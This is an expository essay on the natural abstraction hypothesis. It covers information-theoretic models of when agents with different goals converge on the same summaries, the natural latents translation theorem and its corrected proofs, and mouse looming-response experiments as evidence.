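Agents with different goals have a common interest in variables such as money, energy and territory, because these resources have many uses. The idea resembles *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with many different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. It applies best to agents that plan over long periods and can put the same resource to many uses. It applies less well to a mouse with half a second to escape, which has no time to accumulate resources, or to a flea and a vet, since the flea's supply of blood is of no use to the vet.

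### When an agent can't keep the whole pool

A mathematical essay, *Natural Abstraction*, subtitled *Convergent Preferences Over Information Structures*, makes the dependence on goals precise. Its basic model has four steps.

1. The environment is in one of a finite number of states.
2. An *encoder* turns the state into one of a limited number of signals.
3. The agent sees only the signal and chooses an action.
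4. The agent receives a utility, a number measuring how well it has done, which depends on the state and the action.

The encoder is a summary, and the number of signals limits how much information it can keep. Two agents count as using the same abstraction if the same encoder is best for both, apart from how they label the signals.

Suppose the cat is on the left or the right and is hungry or fed, with all four combinations equally likely. If the mouse and the owner each have only two signals, the mouse should use them to record which side the cat is on, and the owner to record whether it is hungry. An agent with four signals could record both facts.

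The statistician David Blackwell proved that one encoder is at least as good as another for every goal exactly when someone could produce the second encoder's signals from the first's without looking at the environment again. Recording both the side and the hunger is at least as good for every agent as recording the side alone, because an agent can ignore the hunger. But neither of the two-signal encoders is better for every agent. Any way of grouping the states is best for some goal, because an agent's only goal could be to name the correct group.

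The model reproduces the common pool if all the agents' goals depend on one particular system, about which the environment provides evidence. Every agent can then do as well as possible with the same encoder, which groups together all observations that imply the same probabilities for the system. This result extends Wentworth's earlier Gooder Regulator theorem.

Agreement breaks down when the agents have fewer signals than that encoder requires. *Natural Abstraction* reports that no smaller encoder is then best for every goal. In this version of the model, agents that share a pool are guaranteed to agree only if they can hold all of it.

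Agents with less memory can still agree on what to predict if their world gives them all the same means of achieving their goals. In one of the essay's examples, every state has one of four colours and one of five shapes, with all combinations equally likely. An agent can try to bring about any outcome it likes by correctly naming either the colour or the shape. Correctly naming the shape always works, but correctly naming the colour fails 1 per cent of the time.

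| What the agent records | Success rate with four signals | Success rate with five signals |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 99% | about 99% |
| Shape | 80% | 100% |

An agent with four signals can't distinguish all five shapes, so it does best to record the colour, while an agent with five signals does best to record the shape. This holds whichever outcome the agent wants, so agents with equal memory record the same feature even when their goals are very different. But the shape provides no information about the colour, so the four-signal agent's record and the five-signal agent's record have no information in common.

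In another, more encouraging example from the essay, all agents with four signals agree, those with between five and thirteen do not, and those with fourteen agree again. The larger summaries keep everything in the four-signal summary and add distinctions that bring relatively little extra benefit. If the world were like this, a small mind and a large one would share the most valuable part of their abstractions. But the worlds in these examples are constructed to produce agreement or disagreement, and neither shows which kind the physical world resembles.

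One might settle for agreement among most goals instead of all of them, but this is hard to define. In some of the essay's cases, most goals favour one encoder over a second, most favour the second over a third, and most favour the third over the first. The essay avoids such cycles by comparing the average utility that each encoder makes possible. If every outcome is equally likely to be the one an agent wants, an encoder that puts more outcomes within reach will do at least as well on average. Wentworth's player likewise benefits from gathering resources because they keep more outcomes within her reach.

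Limited memory may matter less than the model implies. Wentworth notes that people can reason about what the trees of one species have in common without knowing the species' DNA sequence. They use the fact that such a sequence exists, which takes far less memory to store than the sequence itself. The model also doesn't represent distance or interactions between neighbouring parts. It can show what follows if the same few useful variables are available to different agents, but the reasons for thinking they are available must come from physics.

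### Pressure and a single molecule

Another alignment researcher challenged Wentworth's example of the gas in a box, suggesting that pressure is a useful abstraction only because people care about large-scale patterns. Pressure would be of no use to someone who cared about the exact position of one molecule.

Wentworth replied that, because of chaos, pressure, temperature and volume would still be the best available summary for predicting where that molecule will be much later. The critic answered that knowing the pressure doesn't help you locate the molecule at all. He thought a summary that is useless for predicting something can hardly be natural for someone who wants to predict it.

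Both are right, because one describes the whole pool of information and the other describes what a particular agent needs from it. After a long time, the molecule is about equally likely to be anywhere in the box, so someone predicting its position needs to know the box's size and shape but not the pressure or temperature. Someone predicting its speed needs the temperature. A list of all these quantities has enough information for both people, but it includes some that each of them doesn't need.

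Wentworth also replied that an agent can't choose which large-scale facts to track. Its senses determine what it can distinguish, and it can only choose to discard some of that information. The critic concluded, and Wentworth agreed, that natural abstractions depend on the observer, because an agent with different senses would start from different observations, and the best summary of those might differ too.

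Wentworth did not think that this would lead capable agents to use different abstractions. General intelligence helps with some goals because an agent often finds out only later what it will need. He compares this to a board game in which the players learn how to win only when they are well into the game. Until then, it makes sense to collect resources, gather information and build tools useful under any rules. An agent in this position benefits from learning many abstractions and being able to pick up others quickly.

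Capable agents can also extend their senses. People can't see infrared light, but they have built cameras that detect it. The critic restated Wentworth's view as the claim that agents start with different observations, but their differences shrink as each keeps building instruments and concepts to reach facts it couldn't observe before. Wentworth accepted this version, though the critic still wanted a quantitative argument for it.

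A reader of the exchange disagreed, arguing that an agent may be able to learn an abstraction in principle but not in practice, because a new concept may depend on many layers of other concepts that the agent lacks. He also thought the gas example was misleading, since almost any goal involving the gas leads to the same few quantities. In other cases, he argued, there may be a huge number of equally natural abstractions at many levels of detail, and a limited agent will learn only the few that help it. Two agents that could pursue the same intermediate goals will therefore still learn different abstractions if they never actually pursue the same ones.

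Pursuing resources might lead many minds with different final goals to the same concepts, but another reader asked whether anyone without an interest in Jewish dietary law would form the concept of a kosher animal. The reply was that an AI would learn it if it needed to predict people who keep kosher. Sharing an environment can therefore also make agents' concepts overlap. Each agent's goals affect what happens there, so the others may need to understand concepts that matter only to that agent.

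### Two players on a grid

Alfred Harwood argues in *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) that when minds converge on the same abstractions, they do so almost entirely because they are similar. He says they must be alike in their senses, their environments, their goals, and the pressures and physical limits that shaped them. For example, a system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", and someone who has never encountered a laptop won't form the concept "laptop".

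He constructs a case in which two systems differ only in their goals. They play a game on a six-by-six grid of pixels, each black or white. Each system moves a cursor and can change the colour of the pixel beneath it. One scores a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. The other scores for black pixels in the central four-by-four square and white ones around the rim.

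A system with unlimited memory could store a separate rule for each pixel, but Harwood expects that if training favours short programs, the first system will learn the categories "top half" and "bottom half", and the second will learn "middle" and "rim". The two pairs of categories have no information in common. Of the 18 pixels in the top half, eight are in the central square, and the same is true of the bottom half, so knowing which half a pixel is in doesn't help to predict whether it is in the middle.

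This game shows that equal senses, equal memory and a shared environment are not enough for agreement. It doesn't test what happens when distance removes most of the detail, because nothing in it is distant. The pixels don't affect each other, there is no noise, and each pixel counts directly towards the score. The pool is the entire grid, and premise 4 gives no reason to expect two players with different scoring rules to need the same parts of it.

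A commenter considered a version of the game in which both systems play on one board. Each system's moves would then change the pixels the other sees, so each would have to learn the other's categories to predict those changes. This works only if each player is capable enough to model its opponent and the opponent's moves make enough difference to be worth predicting. For example, a mouse doesn't need a vet's concepts, even though both may affect the same cat.

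The commenter who replies most fully accepts that agents must have much the same environment but rejects Harwood's other conditions. Agents with very different senses can still converge, though they need to be more capable. If agents with different goals or limits failed to converge, that would count against the hypothesis. The commenter adds that the goals must reward fairly general abilities and that the agents must acquire them. Less capable agents would use only some of the natural abstractions, and those with similar senses and goals would tend to use similar ones. Capable agents would use them because, in the commenter's view, no other way of reasoning is both efficient and correct.

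Harwood anticipated part of this reply with the example of honeybees, which dance to tell each other where to find flowers. A dance might indicate that the flowers are 40 metres away. Defenders of the hypothesis can say that people understand this concept easily once someone explains it. Harwood answers that people will learn it only if they want to understand bees, and that even those who wanted to needed years of study.

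He answers that premise 4 is about what agents *need* to predict, whereas the defence is mostly about what capable agents *could* learn. If a person could learn any abstraction that a bee uses, that would help someone trying to understand bees, but it wouldn't show that the person and the bee need to predict the same things.

Harwood worries that adding all four conditions would leave the trivial hypothesis that identical systems form identical abstractions. He reports a colleague's more promising suggestion that small changes in goals might produce only small changes in abstractions, while large differences in abstractions would require very strange goals. The mouse and the bird fit this suggestion, but the mouse and the vet do not, because a vet's goals are not especially strange. Testing the suggestion properly would require defining how similar two goals are and how similar two sets of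 abstractions are. Harwood knew of no work that had done this.

### Summaries at different scales

In 2026, an essayist with a background in physics and philosophy argued that such summaries depend on the observer's choices and on the scale at which the observer interacts with the world. The essayist's main example was also a gas. Entropy measures how many detailed arrangements of the molecules are compatible with what an observer can see. Since positions and velocities vary continuously, a physicist has to divide the possibilities into cells before counting them, and classical mechanics doesn't determine how large the cells should be.

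The size of the cells matters little for prediction. For a fixed number of molecules, doubling the size of every cell subtracts the same amount from the entropy of every state. Predictions about which way heat flows or how a gas expands depend only on differences in entropy, so they stay the same.

Which properties an observer distinguishes matters more. Suppose a partition separates two isotopes of neon at the same temperature and pressure. The isotopes are chemically alike but differ slightly in mass. If someone removes the partition, an observer who can't tell the isotopes apart sees no change, while one with a suitable instrument sees them mix and needs an extra variable to describe the mixing. Both observers still use energy, volume and the number of atoms, so here the better instrument adds to the shared summary without replacing any of it.

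The essayist makes a similar point about the choices physicists make when they use the renormalisation group. Koch-Janusz and Ringel's algorithm automates one of these, the choice of block variables, but the researchers still had to choose the blocks.

Her strongest point is that combining knowledge from different scales may produce a patchwork of descriptions rather than a single set of concepts that every mind would reach. For example, physicists describe light as rays when its wavelength is very short and as waves when it is longer. Ray theory predicts infinite brightness near the bright curves where many rays focus, such as those at the bottom of a coffee cup. Wave theory gives the right answer, but physicists need special approximations to extract the pattern from it, and they describe the pattern using ideas from both theories.

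Much of this is consistent with the argument about distance. A summary is sufficient only for targets beyond a certain distance, so agents with targets at different scales should need different summaries, as the flea and the mouse do. Premise 4 requires that agents at similar scales need similar variables, and the essayist allows that strong convergence may hold across a wide range of scales that matter to people. Her objection is a reason not to extend the premise to every possible mind. An agent concerned with how a protein folds and one concerned with the motions of galaxies may both ignore most of the detail in front of them and still have few variables in common.

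## What it takes for two agents to share an abstraction

Even if premise 4 is true and two agents with different goals need to predict the same things about a cat, they may not form similar abstractions, because two models can make identical predictions while working quite differently inside. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this problem famous. Whether premise 5 follows from premise 4 depends on what counts as "the same abstraction".

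### Three meanings of "the same"

Two agents might share an abstraction in any of three senses.

- *The same information*: someone with unlimited computing power could work out either agent's record from the other's.
- *Translatable concepts*: someone could match one agent's concepts with the other's and convert between them with a feasible amount of computation.
- *The same internal encoding*: both agents store the concept in the same way, for example as the same pattern of activity in the same kind of cells.

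One mouse might store the cat's position as a distance and a direction, and another as distances from two walls. A little trigonometry converts one record into the other, so the mice share the abstraction in the first two senses but not the third. A long record of the cat's movements and a copy scrambled by a rule that nobody could feasibly reverse are the same only in the first sense.

The argument requires that two agents' concepts can be translated into each other. *Natural Abstractions* describes the intuitive claim that different systems' abstractions are "recognizably the same", so that translating between them is relatively easy. Containing the same information is not enough, because by that standard the scrambled record and the original would be the same abstraction. But the agents don't need to encode their concepts identically. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, who study when neural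 networks have similar internal representations, argue that a measure of similarity should ignore changes that don't affect a model's predictions. One such change is replacing a distance and direction with distances from two walls.

### Alice and Bob explain some paw prints

The main theorem on this question comes from *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025). It concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables, or *latents*.

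Suppose a cat crosses a snowy garden and leaves prints in one patch of snow by the gate and another by the shed. Let X₁ and X₂ be the full detail of the two patches. Each patch shows whether the cat was walking towards the house or away from it. The other details, such as how the snow crumbled around each print, are unrelated between the patches. Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent, Λ_A, is the direction the cat walked. Bob's latent, Λ_B, is whether the cat was hungry, because in his model a hungry cat always walks towards the house and a fed one always walks away.

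A latent satisfies **mediation** if it accounts for all the dependence between the observations:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

Once someone knows the cat's direction, one patch of snow no longer helps her predict the other. The same is true once she knows whether the cat was hungry.

A latent satisfies **redundancy** if each observation is enough to determine it:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

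Here f₁ and f₂ are rules for reading the latent off each patch. Requiring each patch to give the latent by itself is stricter than defining redundancy by resampling, which lets the remaining parts jointly restore a lost value. A latent that satisfies both conditions, such as the cat's direction, is a *natural latent*. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example from physics is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and given the temperature, the molecules in well-separated chunks are roughly independent.

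### Why Bob's variable determines Alice's

According to the theorem, if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's latent satisfies mediation, then Alice's latent is a function of Bob's.

1. Given Bob's latent, the two patches are independent.
2. Anything that someone reads off the first patch is therefore independent of anything she reads off the second, given Bob's latent.
3. Alice's latent can be read off either patch, and the two readings always match. They match in Bob's model too, because he gives the same probabilities to the observations.
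4. Two independent quantities can match every time only if neither of them varies. So once Bob's latent has a particular value, Alice's latent has only one possible value.

Suppose Bob's latent did not determine the cat's direction, leaving towards and away equally likely. Since the patches are independent given his latent, they would show opposite directions half the time. They never do, so his latent must determine the direction.

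Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with diagrams of how probabilities factorise. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a shorter algebraic proof that uses mutual information.

If Alice knows only that Bob's latent satisfies mediation, she needs redundancy to guarantee that her latent is a function of his. Bob could use the entire first patch, X₁, as his latent, because once he knows X₁, it can't provide any further information about the second patch, X₂. Alice's latent would then have to be a function of X₁. Bob could equally well use X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂, and redundancy consists of these two requirements.

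These conditions are the most general ones only if Bob can choose this freely. If Alice knew that Bob never memorised whole patches, a weaker condition might be enough. The result also assumes that Alice's latent satisfies mediation. Without that assumption, she could choose a constant latent, which doesn't explain anything even though it is a function of every variable.

The guarantee applies in only one direction. If Bob's latent records both the cat's hunger and the weather, he can work out Alice's latent, but she can't work out the weather from the cat's direction. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, so Alice and Bob have the same information. A natural latent is therefore the smallest variable that satisfies mediation and the largest that satisfies redundancy. *Approximately deterministic natural latents* illustrates both properties with a die of unknown bias.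 To reasonable precision, the bias is the smallest summary of everything in the first 1,000 rolls that is relevant to the next 1,000. It is also the most information that someone could calculate from each set of rolls separately.

### When the conditions hold only roughly

Most interesting natural latents are approximate. The *mediation error*, ε_med, is the information that the observations still share once someone knows the latent. The *redundancy error*, ε_red, is the uncertainty about the latent that can remain after she has seen only one observation. Both are in bits. If Bob's latent has mediation error ε_med and Alice's has redundancy error ε_red, then

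uncertainty about Λ_A given Λ_B ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips the coin 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias satisfies mediation exactly. The majority in the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch almost always has the same majority unless the coin is close to fair. On average, someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the bias has at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority. The actual figure is about 0.04 bits, so the bound is loose here but still informative.

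The bound gets worse as the number of separate observations grows. Treating 1,000 rolls of a die as 1,000 observations gives a poor guarantee, and a single roll provides little information about the die's bias. Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one observation and the last 500 as the other.

### A cat in a house with two floors

Neither condition involves distance, but both connect to prediction over long times through what Wentworth and Lorell call *timescale separation* in a Markov chain. Over some number of steps, T, one component of the chain's state almost certainly stays the same, while the rest changes so much that its starting value no longer matters. The lasting component should then be an approximate natural latent between the first state and the state T steps later.

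Suppose a house has two floors, each with a front room and a back room, and a cat is equally likely to start in any of the four rooms. Every minute there is a 20 per cent chance that it switches between front and back. Independently, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that it changes floor, because the stair door is nearly always shut. The two observations are the cat's starting room and its room some minutes later, and the candidate for a natural latent is the floor it starts on.

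| Minutes between observations | Mediation error | Redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 bits | 0.001 bits |
| 20 | a billionth of a bit | 0.02 bits |
| 1,000 | practically none | 0.44 bits |
| 20,000 | practically none | 1.00 bits |

When the observations are one minute apart, the floor isn't a natural latent, because a cat in a front room will probably still be in a front room. When they are 20 minutes apart, the floor accounts for practically all of the dependence between them, and someone who sees only the later room can nearly always tell which floor the cat started on. If another agent fully explains the same dependence with a different variable, such as whether the cat got past the stair door before someone shut it, that variable must determine the starting floor to within about 0.04 bits.

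At 20,000 minutes, or about two weeks, the two observations share almost nothing, so a constant works as the natural latent. In between, at 1,000 minutes, neither the floor nor a constant works well, because the later room no longer reliably reveals the starting floor, but a constant would leave 0.56 bits of dependence unexplained. The floor is a good natural latent only within a limited range of times, like the plateaus in the telephone example. The translation theorem has an advantage over the Telephone theorem here because it applies to any finite separation and bounds the error.

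### A flawed proof and its replacement

Wentworth and Lorell also use a looser definition of redundancy, which requires only that once either observation is known, the other provides no more information about the latent. They call a latent *stochastic* if it meets this looser condition and *deterministic* if each observation alone determines it.

A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gave the example of a mirror that may fog up and a person who may get goose pimples, both depending on the temperature. If both happen below about the same temperature, the temperature explains why they tend to occur together. Someone who has seen the mirror learns nothing more about the temperature from the person's skin, but she still doesn't know exactly what it is. The temperature is therefore a stochastic natural latent. The deterministic natural latent is cruder,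 since it records only whether the temperature is below the threshold.

Stochastic latents are easier to look for in data, because a researcher can search for three variables such that each one accounts for the dependence between the other two. But only deterministic latents have the clean translation guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell therefore conjectured that wherever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with comparable errors, but the proof they published in 2025 was wrong.

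Alfred Harwood, who devised the grid game with two scoring rules, found the mistake with Jeremy Gillen. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (Harwood and Gillen, 2026), they describe working through the proof for about 20 hours before finding a fatal flaw in one step. Wentworth and Lorell had claimed that replacing a latent with a new one, drawn at random using only one of the observations, approximately preserves redundancy as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) recovers a version of the step by using a different measure of how far apart two distributions are.

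In August 2026, Lorell announced a new proof of the conjecture itself in *Redux*. He had spent about a month getting large language models to write it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. A reader who had independently stated the same conjecture in Lean confirmed that the proof established his version too. The proof is so convoluted that Lorell didn't try to explain it in prose.

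The deterministic latent's errors add up to at most a constant multiple of the stochastic latent's. Lorell's constant was 1,771. If the stochastic errors total a thousandth of a bit, the deterministic errors could reach almost 1.8 bits, so the bound is useless for a concept that holds only one bit. In the comments, readers reported cutting the constant to 96, which would lower the bound to about 0.1 bits. Another reader reported a proof that the constant can't be lower than 1.948, and Lorell's numerical tests had suggested a true value of around 2.

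The translation theorem uses the deterministic definition throughout, so none of this affects the theorem itself. It does bear on how widely the theorem applies, because a researcher who finds a stochastic latent in data now has some assurance that a deterministic one exists nearby.

### Two mice that have no natural latent

Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. In the exact case, one exists only if some quantity always has the same value in both observations and accounts for all the dependence between them. The Telephone theorem involves the same kind of deterministic constraint.

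The two mice that listen for the cat, each right nine times in ten, don't meet this condition. The cat's side satisfies mediation exactly but fails redundancy, because someone who knows what one mouse heard still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which side the cat is on. A constant would satisfy redundancy, but it wouldn't explain the 0.32 bits of information that the mice's reports share.

With enough mice, the cat's side is very nearly a natural latent between two groups of them. If each group has 25 mice, the majority in either group is wrong about the side only about once in six million times. Whether two agents can share a concept in this sense therefore depends on how much evidence each part of the world contains, as well as on how the agents think.

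### Agents who don't quite agree

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already assign the same probabilities to the same observations and divide them into parts in the same way. They can disagree about everything else, but this is still a lot to assume about agents with different goals or senses. In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Harwood suspects that, for any abstraction, one could change what a system can observe so that it fails to form that abstraction. The theorem doesn't cover such a case, because it starts with observations that both agents predict.

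Approximate agreement on predictions isn't always enough either. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are strings of a million random bits. Alice is almost certain the strings are identical, while Bob is almost certain they are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of one in 2⁵⁰. Alice's natural latent is then the whole string, and Bob's is a constant, so the two latents differ by a million bits. But the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits. Longer strings would increase the difference between the latents but not the divergence, so no fixed multiple of the divergence can bound the difference between the latents.

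Alice and Bob's disagreement would also almost disappear once they saw a single pair of strings, if the same relation held for later pairs. The counterexample is therefore more serious for agents who never test their predictions against the same evidence than for agents who learn in a shared environment.

### Having the information and having the concept

Bob can satisfy the theorem without having anything like Alice's concept. If his latent is the whole patch of snow by the gate, the cat's direction is a function of it, but he may never have worked the direction out. Similarly, the light entering a mouse's eyes may be enough to determine where the cat is, but the mouse has no concept of the cat's position until its brain extracts that information. The theorem guarantees that the information is available to Bob, but premise 5 also requires him to use it in a form that someone could recognise.

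*Natural Abstractions* gives the extreme case of a *one-way permutation*, a scrambling rule that is easy to apply but practically impossible to undo. If Bob stores Alice's latent scrambled this way, her latent is in principle a function of his record, but calculating it would take far too long. Jenner, Lang and Chan conclude that information theory alone may not be able to express the claim that two minds have recognisably similar concepts. Other researchers have developed a version of information theory that allows for limits on computation, but it is unclear how much of the existing theory would carry over.

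The problem is less severe for small concepts. The cat's position to the nearest ten centimetres takes 17 bits, so it has only about 130,000 possible values. Someone who knew Bob's rule could scramble every value and make a table for translating back. If the summaries that matter at a distance are as small as premise 3 requires, many of them could feasibly be translated this way. But the method fails if Bob mixes the position with a few hundred random bits before scrambling it, because the table would then be too long to make.

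An agent that acts on what it knows is also unlikely to store that knowledge in a form it can't read. If a mouse runs away from a cat, some process in its brain must convert the cat's stored position into an escape direction within a fraction of a second. An observer who could study that process could feasibly read at least the part of the record that the mouse uses. This is a reason to expect translation to be easier in practice than the worst case suggests, but nobody has proved a theorem to that effect.

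### A gear's speed and temperature

Two agents can agree perfectly on information and still have different concepts. In a spinning gear at a uniform temperature, any sizeable patch of the metal reveals both the speed and the temperature. Distant patches are roughly independent given both, so the natural latent between patches is the pair. Speed alone isn't a natural latent, because patches that share a known speed also share an unknown temperature.

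An agent could instead store the sum and difference of the gear's speed and temperature, in suitable units, and this pair would be an equally good natural latent. The problem gets worse if each agent has room for only one number. Suppose that speed and temperature vary independently along bell curves with the same spread, and that Alice tracks their sum while Bob tracks speed minus temperature. The two numbers are statistically independent, so knowing Alice's provides no information about Bob's. Yet both are redundant across the gear, and anyone who knew the natural latent could calculate them.

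The example of Alice and Bob doesn't contradict the theorem, because neither number satisfies mediation. But it shows that two agents with limited memories could draw on the same natural latent and still share nothing. Wentworth's claim that minds use a roughly discrete set of abstractions would rule this out. Jenner, Lang and Chan don't expect the set to be perfectly discrete, since agents with different values or environments may do best with slightly different abstractions. The claim is that these variations are too small for one abstraction to blend into another.

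The definition doesn't separate the gear's speed from its temperature, but the gear's surroundings may. Suppose the gear turns a second gear of the same size that is thermally insulated from it. The two gears share a speed but not a temperature, so the natural latent between them is the speed alone. A metal plate that the first gear warms without touching would carry information about the gear's temperature but not its speed. An agent that deals with the gear in many settings would then have a reason to keep the two quantities separate. It isn't known how often the world separates variables in this way, or whether the result is always the same set of variables.

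### Whether learning finds these variables

The translation theorem describes what follows if an agent uses natural latents. Showing that agents come to use them would take what Wentworth calls a *selection theorem*, a result showing that a system under a certain selection pressure, such as evolution or the training of a neural network, will develop a certain property. Jenner, Lang and Chan knew of no selection theorem for convergence in 2023, and *Natural Latents* doesn't contain one either.

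Wentworth and Lorell give two intuitive reasons to expect convergence. A system that predicts some observations from others through a narrow channel should tend to send the natural latent through it, because that is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation. A system that must cope with losing any single input should also tend to track the natural latent, because it is the largest variable that can be recovered from each input alone. Both reasons are plausible, but they assume that the system is already close to the best solution. A reviewer of *Natural Abstractions* argued that the theory needs to engage with the mathematics of learning, which studies how many examples and how much computation a system needs to learn a given concept.

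Charlie Steiner (2022) argues in *Take 5* that even if natural abstractions exist and would be useful to everyone, people and neural networks are too "lazy" to learn them all. Once a network can solve a problem one way, learning a second way doesn't improve its score, so training doesn't push it to find one. Which solution it finds first can depend on how it was initialized. Encouraging exploration can help, but a network that finds a better method may forget the old one. Steiner expects both people and networks to miss a sizeable fraction of the abstractions that most agents would find useful.

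Steiner distinguishes abstractions that are merely useful from those an agent needs to do a task at all. A system that performs the task must have learned the necessary ones, but he suspects that these are mostly very basic concepts, such as a discrete object. He doubts that they include anything as specific as "human values".

Wentworth replied that he means something between the two. In his view, natural abstractions are the ones that "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures" converge on. Local selection improves a system through small changes, as evolution and the training of neural networks do, and it can't reach every useful structure. This definition allows for laziness, since an abstraction that small improvements never reach wouldn't count as natural. But only experiments or a selection theorem could identify the abstractions that small improvements do reach.

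When information is redundant, two agents can learn different cues and still track the same fact, as long as each cue is reliable. For example, one mouse might learn to detect a cat by its footsteps and another by its smell, without either learning the other's method. A cue that works only for a while can hide a difference in what the agents are tracking. A mouse that learns to flee from the bell on a cat's collar will behave just like the others until the cat loses its collar, and only then will it become clear that the mouse was tracking the bell.

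## What animals, people and neural networks track

Many experiments on real agents show whether different agents form similar abstractions, which is the conclusion in premise 5. Very few show whether agents do so for the reason the argument gives, that only coarse variables have predictable effects far away.

Agents can share an abstraction for reasons other than its usefulness for predicting distant parts of their environment. Two mice may have inherited the same nerve circuits, and two neural networks may have learned from the same photographs or have nearly the same design. A shared abstraction is therefore good evidence for the explanation based on prediction only if the agents differ in ancestry, data and design.

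Unlike these rival explanations, the argument that distance makes fine detail useless also implies that an agent which must predict further ahead should keep a coarser summary, even if nothing else about it changes.

### What makes a mouse run or freeze

In *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, Yilmaz and Meister (2013) put mice in a box with a screen for a ceiling and a covered nest in one corner. When a mouse walked into the middle, a black disc appeared overhead and grew from 2 to 20 degrees across in a quarter of a second, roughly as the outline of a diving hawk would. Most of the mice ran to the nest, and the others froze. Three of the first ten started running before the disc reached its full size. Mice react like this the first time they see the disc, so they don't have to learn the response.

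The disc has no wings, beak or feathers, so a mouse can be frightened without these details. The way the disc changes does matter. No mouse ran within a second when Yilmaz and Meister showed a white disc that expanded or shrank, or a disc that dimmed without growing. They also varied the speed of expansion from 0.35 to 350 degrees per second, and mice ran within a second only at 35.

A small disc that glides across the ceiling without growing, like a bird cruising in the distance, usually makes mice freeze, as De Franceschi and colleagues found in *Vision Guides Selection of Freeze or Flight Defense Strategies in Mice* (2016). The mice in *Different coding characteristics between flight and freezing in dorsal periaqueductal gray* also mostly froze under gliding discs, but mostly fled from expanding ones. In another experiment, mice retreated on 80 per cent of trials with an expanding disc,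 20 per cent with a small gliding disc and none with a contracting disc.

The position of the disc matters too. In *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse*, Solomon, Janbon and colleagues (2023) showed mice both kinds of disc on an overhead screen and on a side screen. A mouse that froze and then escaped counts in both columns.

| Disc | Trials with an escape | Trials with freezing |
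|---|---|---|
| Expanding, overhead | 75% | 11% |
| Expanding, at the side | 53% | 46% |
| Small and gliding, overhead | 19% | 56% |
| Small and gliding, at the side | 5% | 49% |

When the small disc moved past near the floor, mice approached the screen on 80 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent of similar periods with no disc. Mice hunt crickets, and a small dark thing near the ground may be food. The same disc can therefore attract or alarm a mouse, depending on where it appears.

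### An owl, a kite and a falling apple

In *A simple threat-detection strategy in mice*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2020) found that mice were most likely to flee from a disc that grew from 10 to 40 degrees across at between 57 and 320 degrees per second. They tended to freeze if it grew more slowly, and to stand on their hind legs and look up if it grew much faster. Yilmaz and Meister's lower figure of 35 degrees per second probably describes the movement of each edge, because the width of their standard disc grew by 18 degrees in a quarter of a second, or 72 degrees per second, which is within the range that made mice flee.

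Suppose a round object of radius r approaches at a constant speed v. At a time t before it arrives, its width in the mouse's field of view is

θ = 2 arctan( r / vt ).

The object's size and speed affect this angle only through the ratio r/v, the time the object takes to travel its own radius. A large, fast object therefore looks exactly like a small, slow one with the same ratio. Yang and colleagues simulated four flying animals with different ratios. The formula gives how long each animal's outline stays within the range that makes mice flee.

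| Simulated animal | r/v | Time within the range | Did mice reach the refuge sooner than with no disc? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 2 ms | none | No |
| Dragonfly | 5 ms | about 15 ms | No |
| Kite (a bird of prey) | 25 ms | about 130 ms | Yes |
| Owl | 66.7 ms | about 180 ms | Yes |

The outline's size and rate of growth are thus enough to separate these birds of prey from these insects. But the rule can fail. When Yang and colleagues simulated an apple falling from a tree, which could injure a mouse, the mice moved faster but reached the refuge no sooner than they did with no disc.

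An animal can use the same two quantities to estimate how long it has before a collision. While an approaching object still looks small, dividing its angular width by the rate at which it is growing gives roughly the time until it arrives. For example, a cat 20 centimetres wide, 4 metres away and running towards a mouse at 8 metres per second, looks about 2.9 degrees wide. Its angular width is growing by about 5.7 degrees per second, so it will arrive in about half a second. The mouse can therefore get this time from the image without knowing the cat's distance or speed. But mice don't rely on this time alone, since they flee from an owl but not from a fly due to arrive at the same moment.

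These features are coarse, as premise 3 implies. But a mouse might use coarse features even if fine detail had perfectly predictable effects, because its eyesight is poor and a quarter of a second leaves little time for processing. The experiments also used only plain shapes, so they show that a mouse can react without seeing feathers, but not that it would ignore a real hawk's feathers.

### Animals that aren't closely related

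Laboratory mice are a poor test of convergence because they inherit much the same brain. Comparing related species helps only a little. In *Ambient Light Impacts Innate Behaviors of New-World and Old-World Mice*, some house mice and some mice of two American species stopped moving when researchers showed them the same overhead threats. All three species could have inherited this reaction from a shared ancestor.

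Locusts and pigeons are a better test, since their last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago. Hein, Altshuler and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Natural Behavior*, describe neurons in both that respond selectively to expanding shapes. They also report that the rule linking what an animal sees to when it flees appears to have much the same form in distantly related species. Insect and bird brains are built very differently, so neither a common design nor recent common ancestry is likely to explain the similarity. However, both animals face the same geometry, because anything on a collision course grows in the field of view.

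Fruit flies provide some evidence on whether minds keep such variables separate. According to Yang and colleagues, a fly's brain handles the size of an approaching object and its speed of expansion in separate pathways. A brain could in principle store these two quantities as arbitrary mixtures, just as it could a gear's speed and temperature, but the fly's brain seems to keep them apart.

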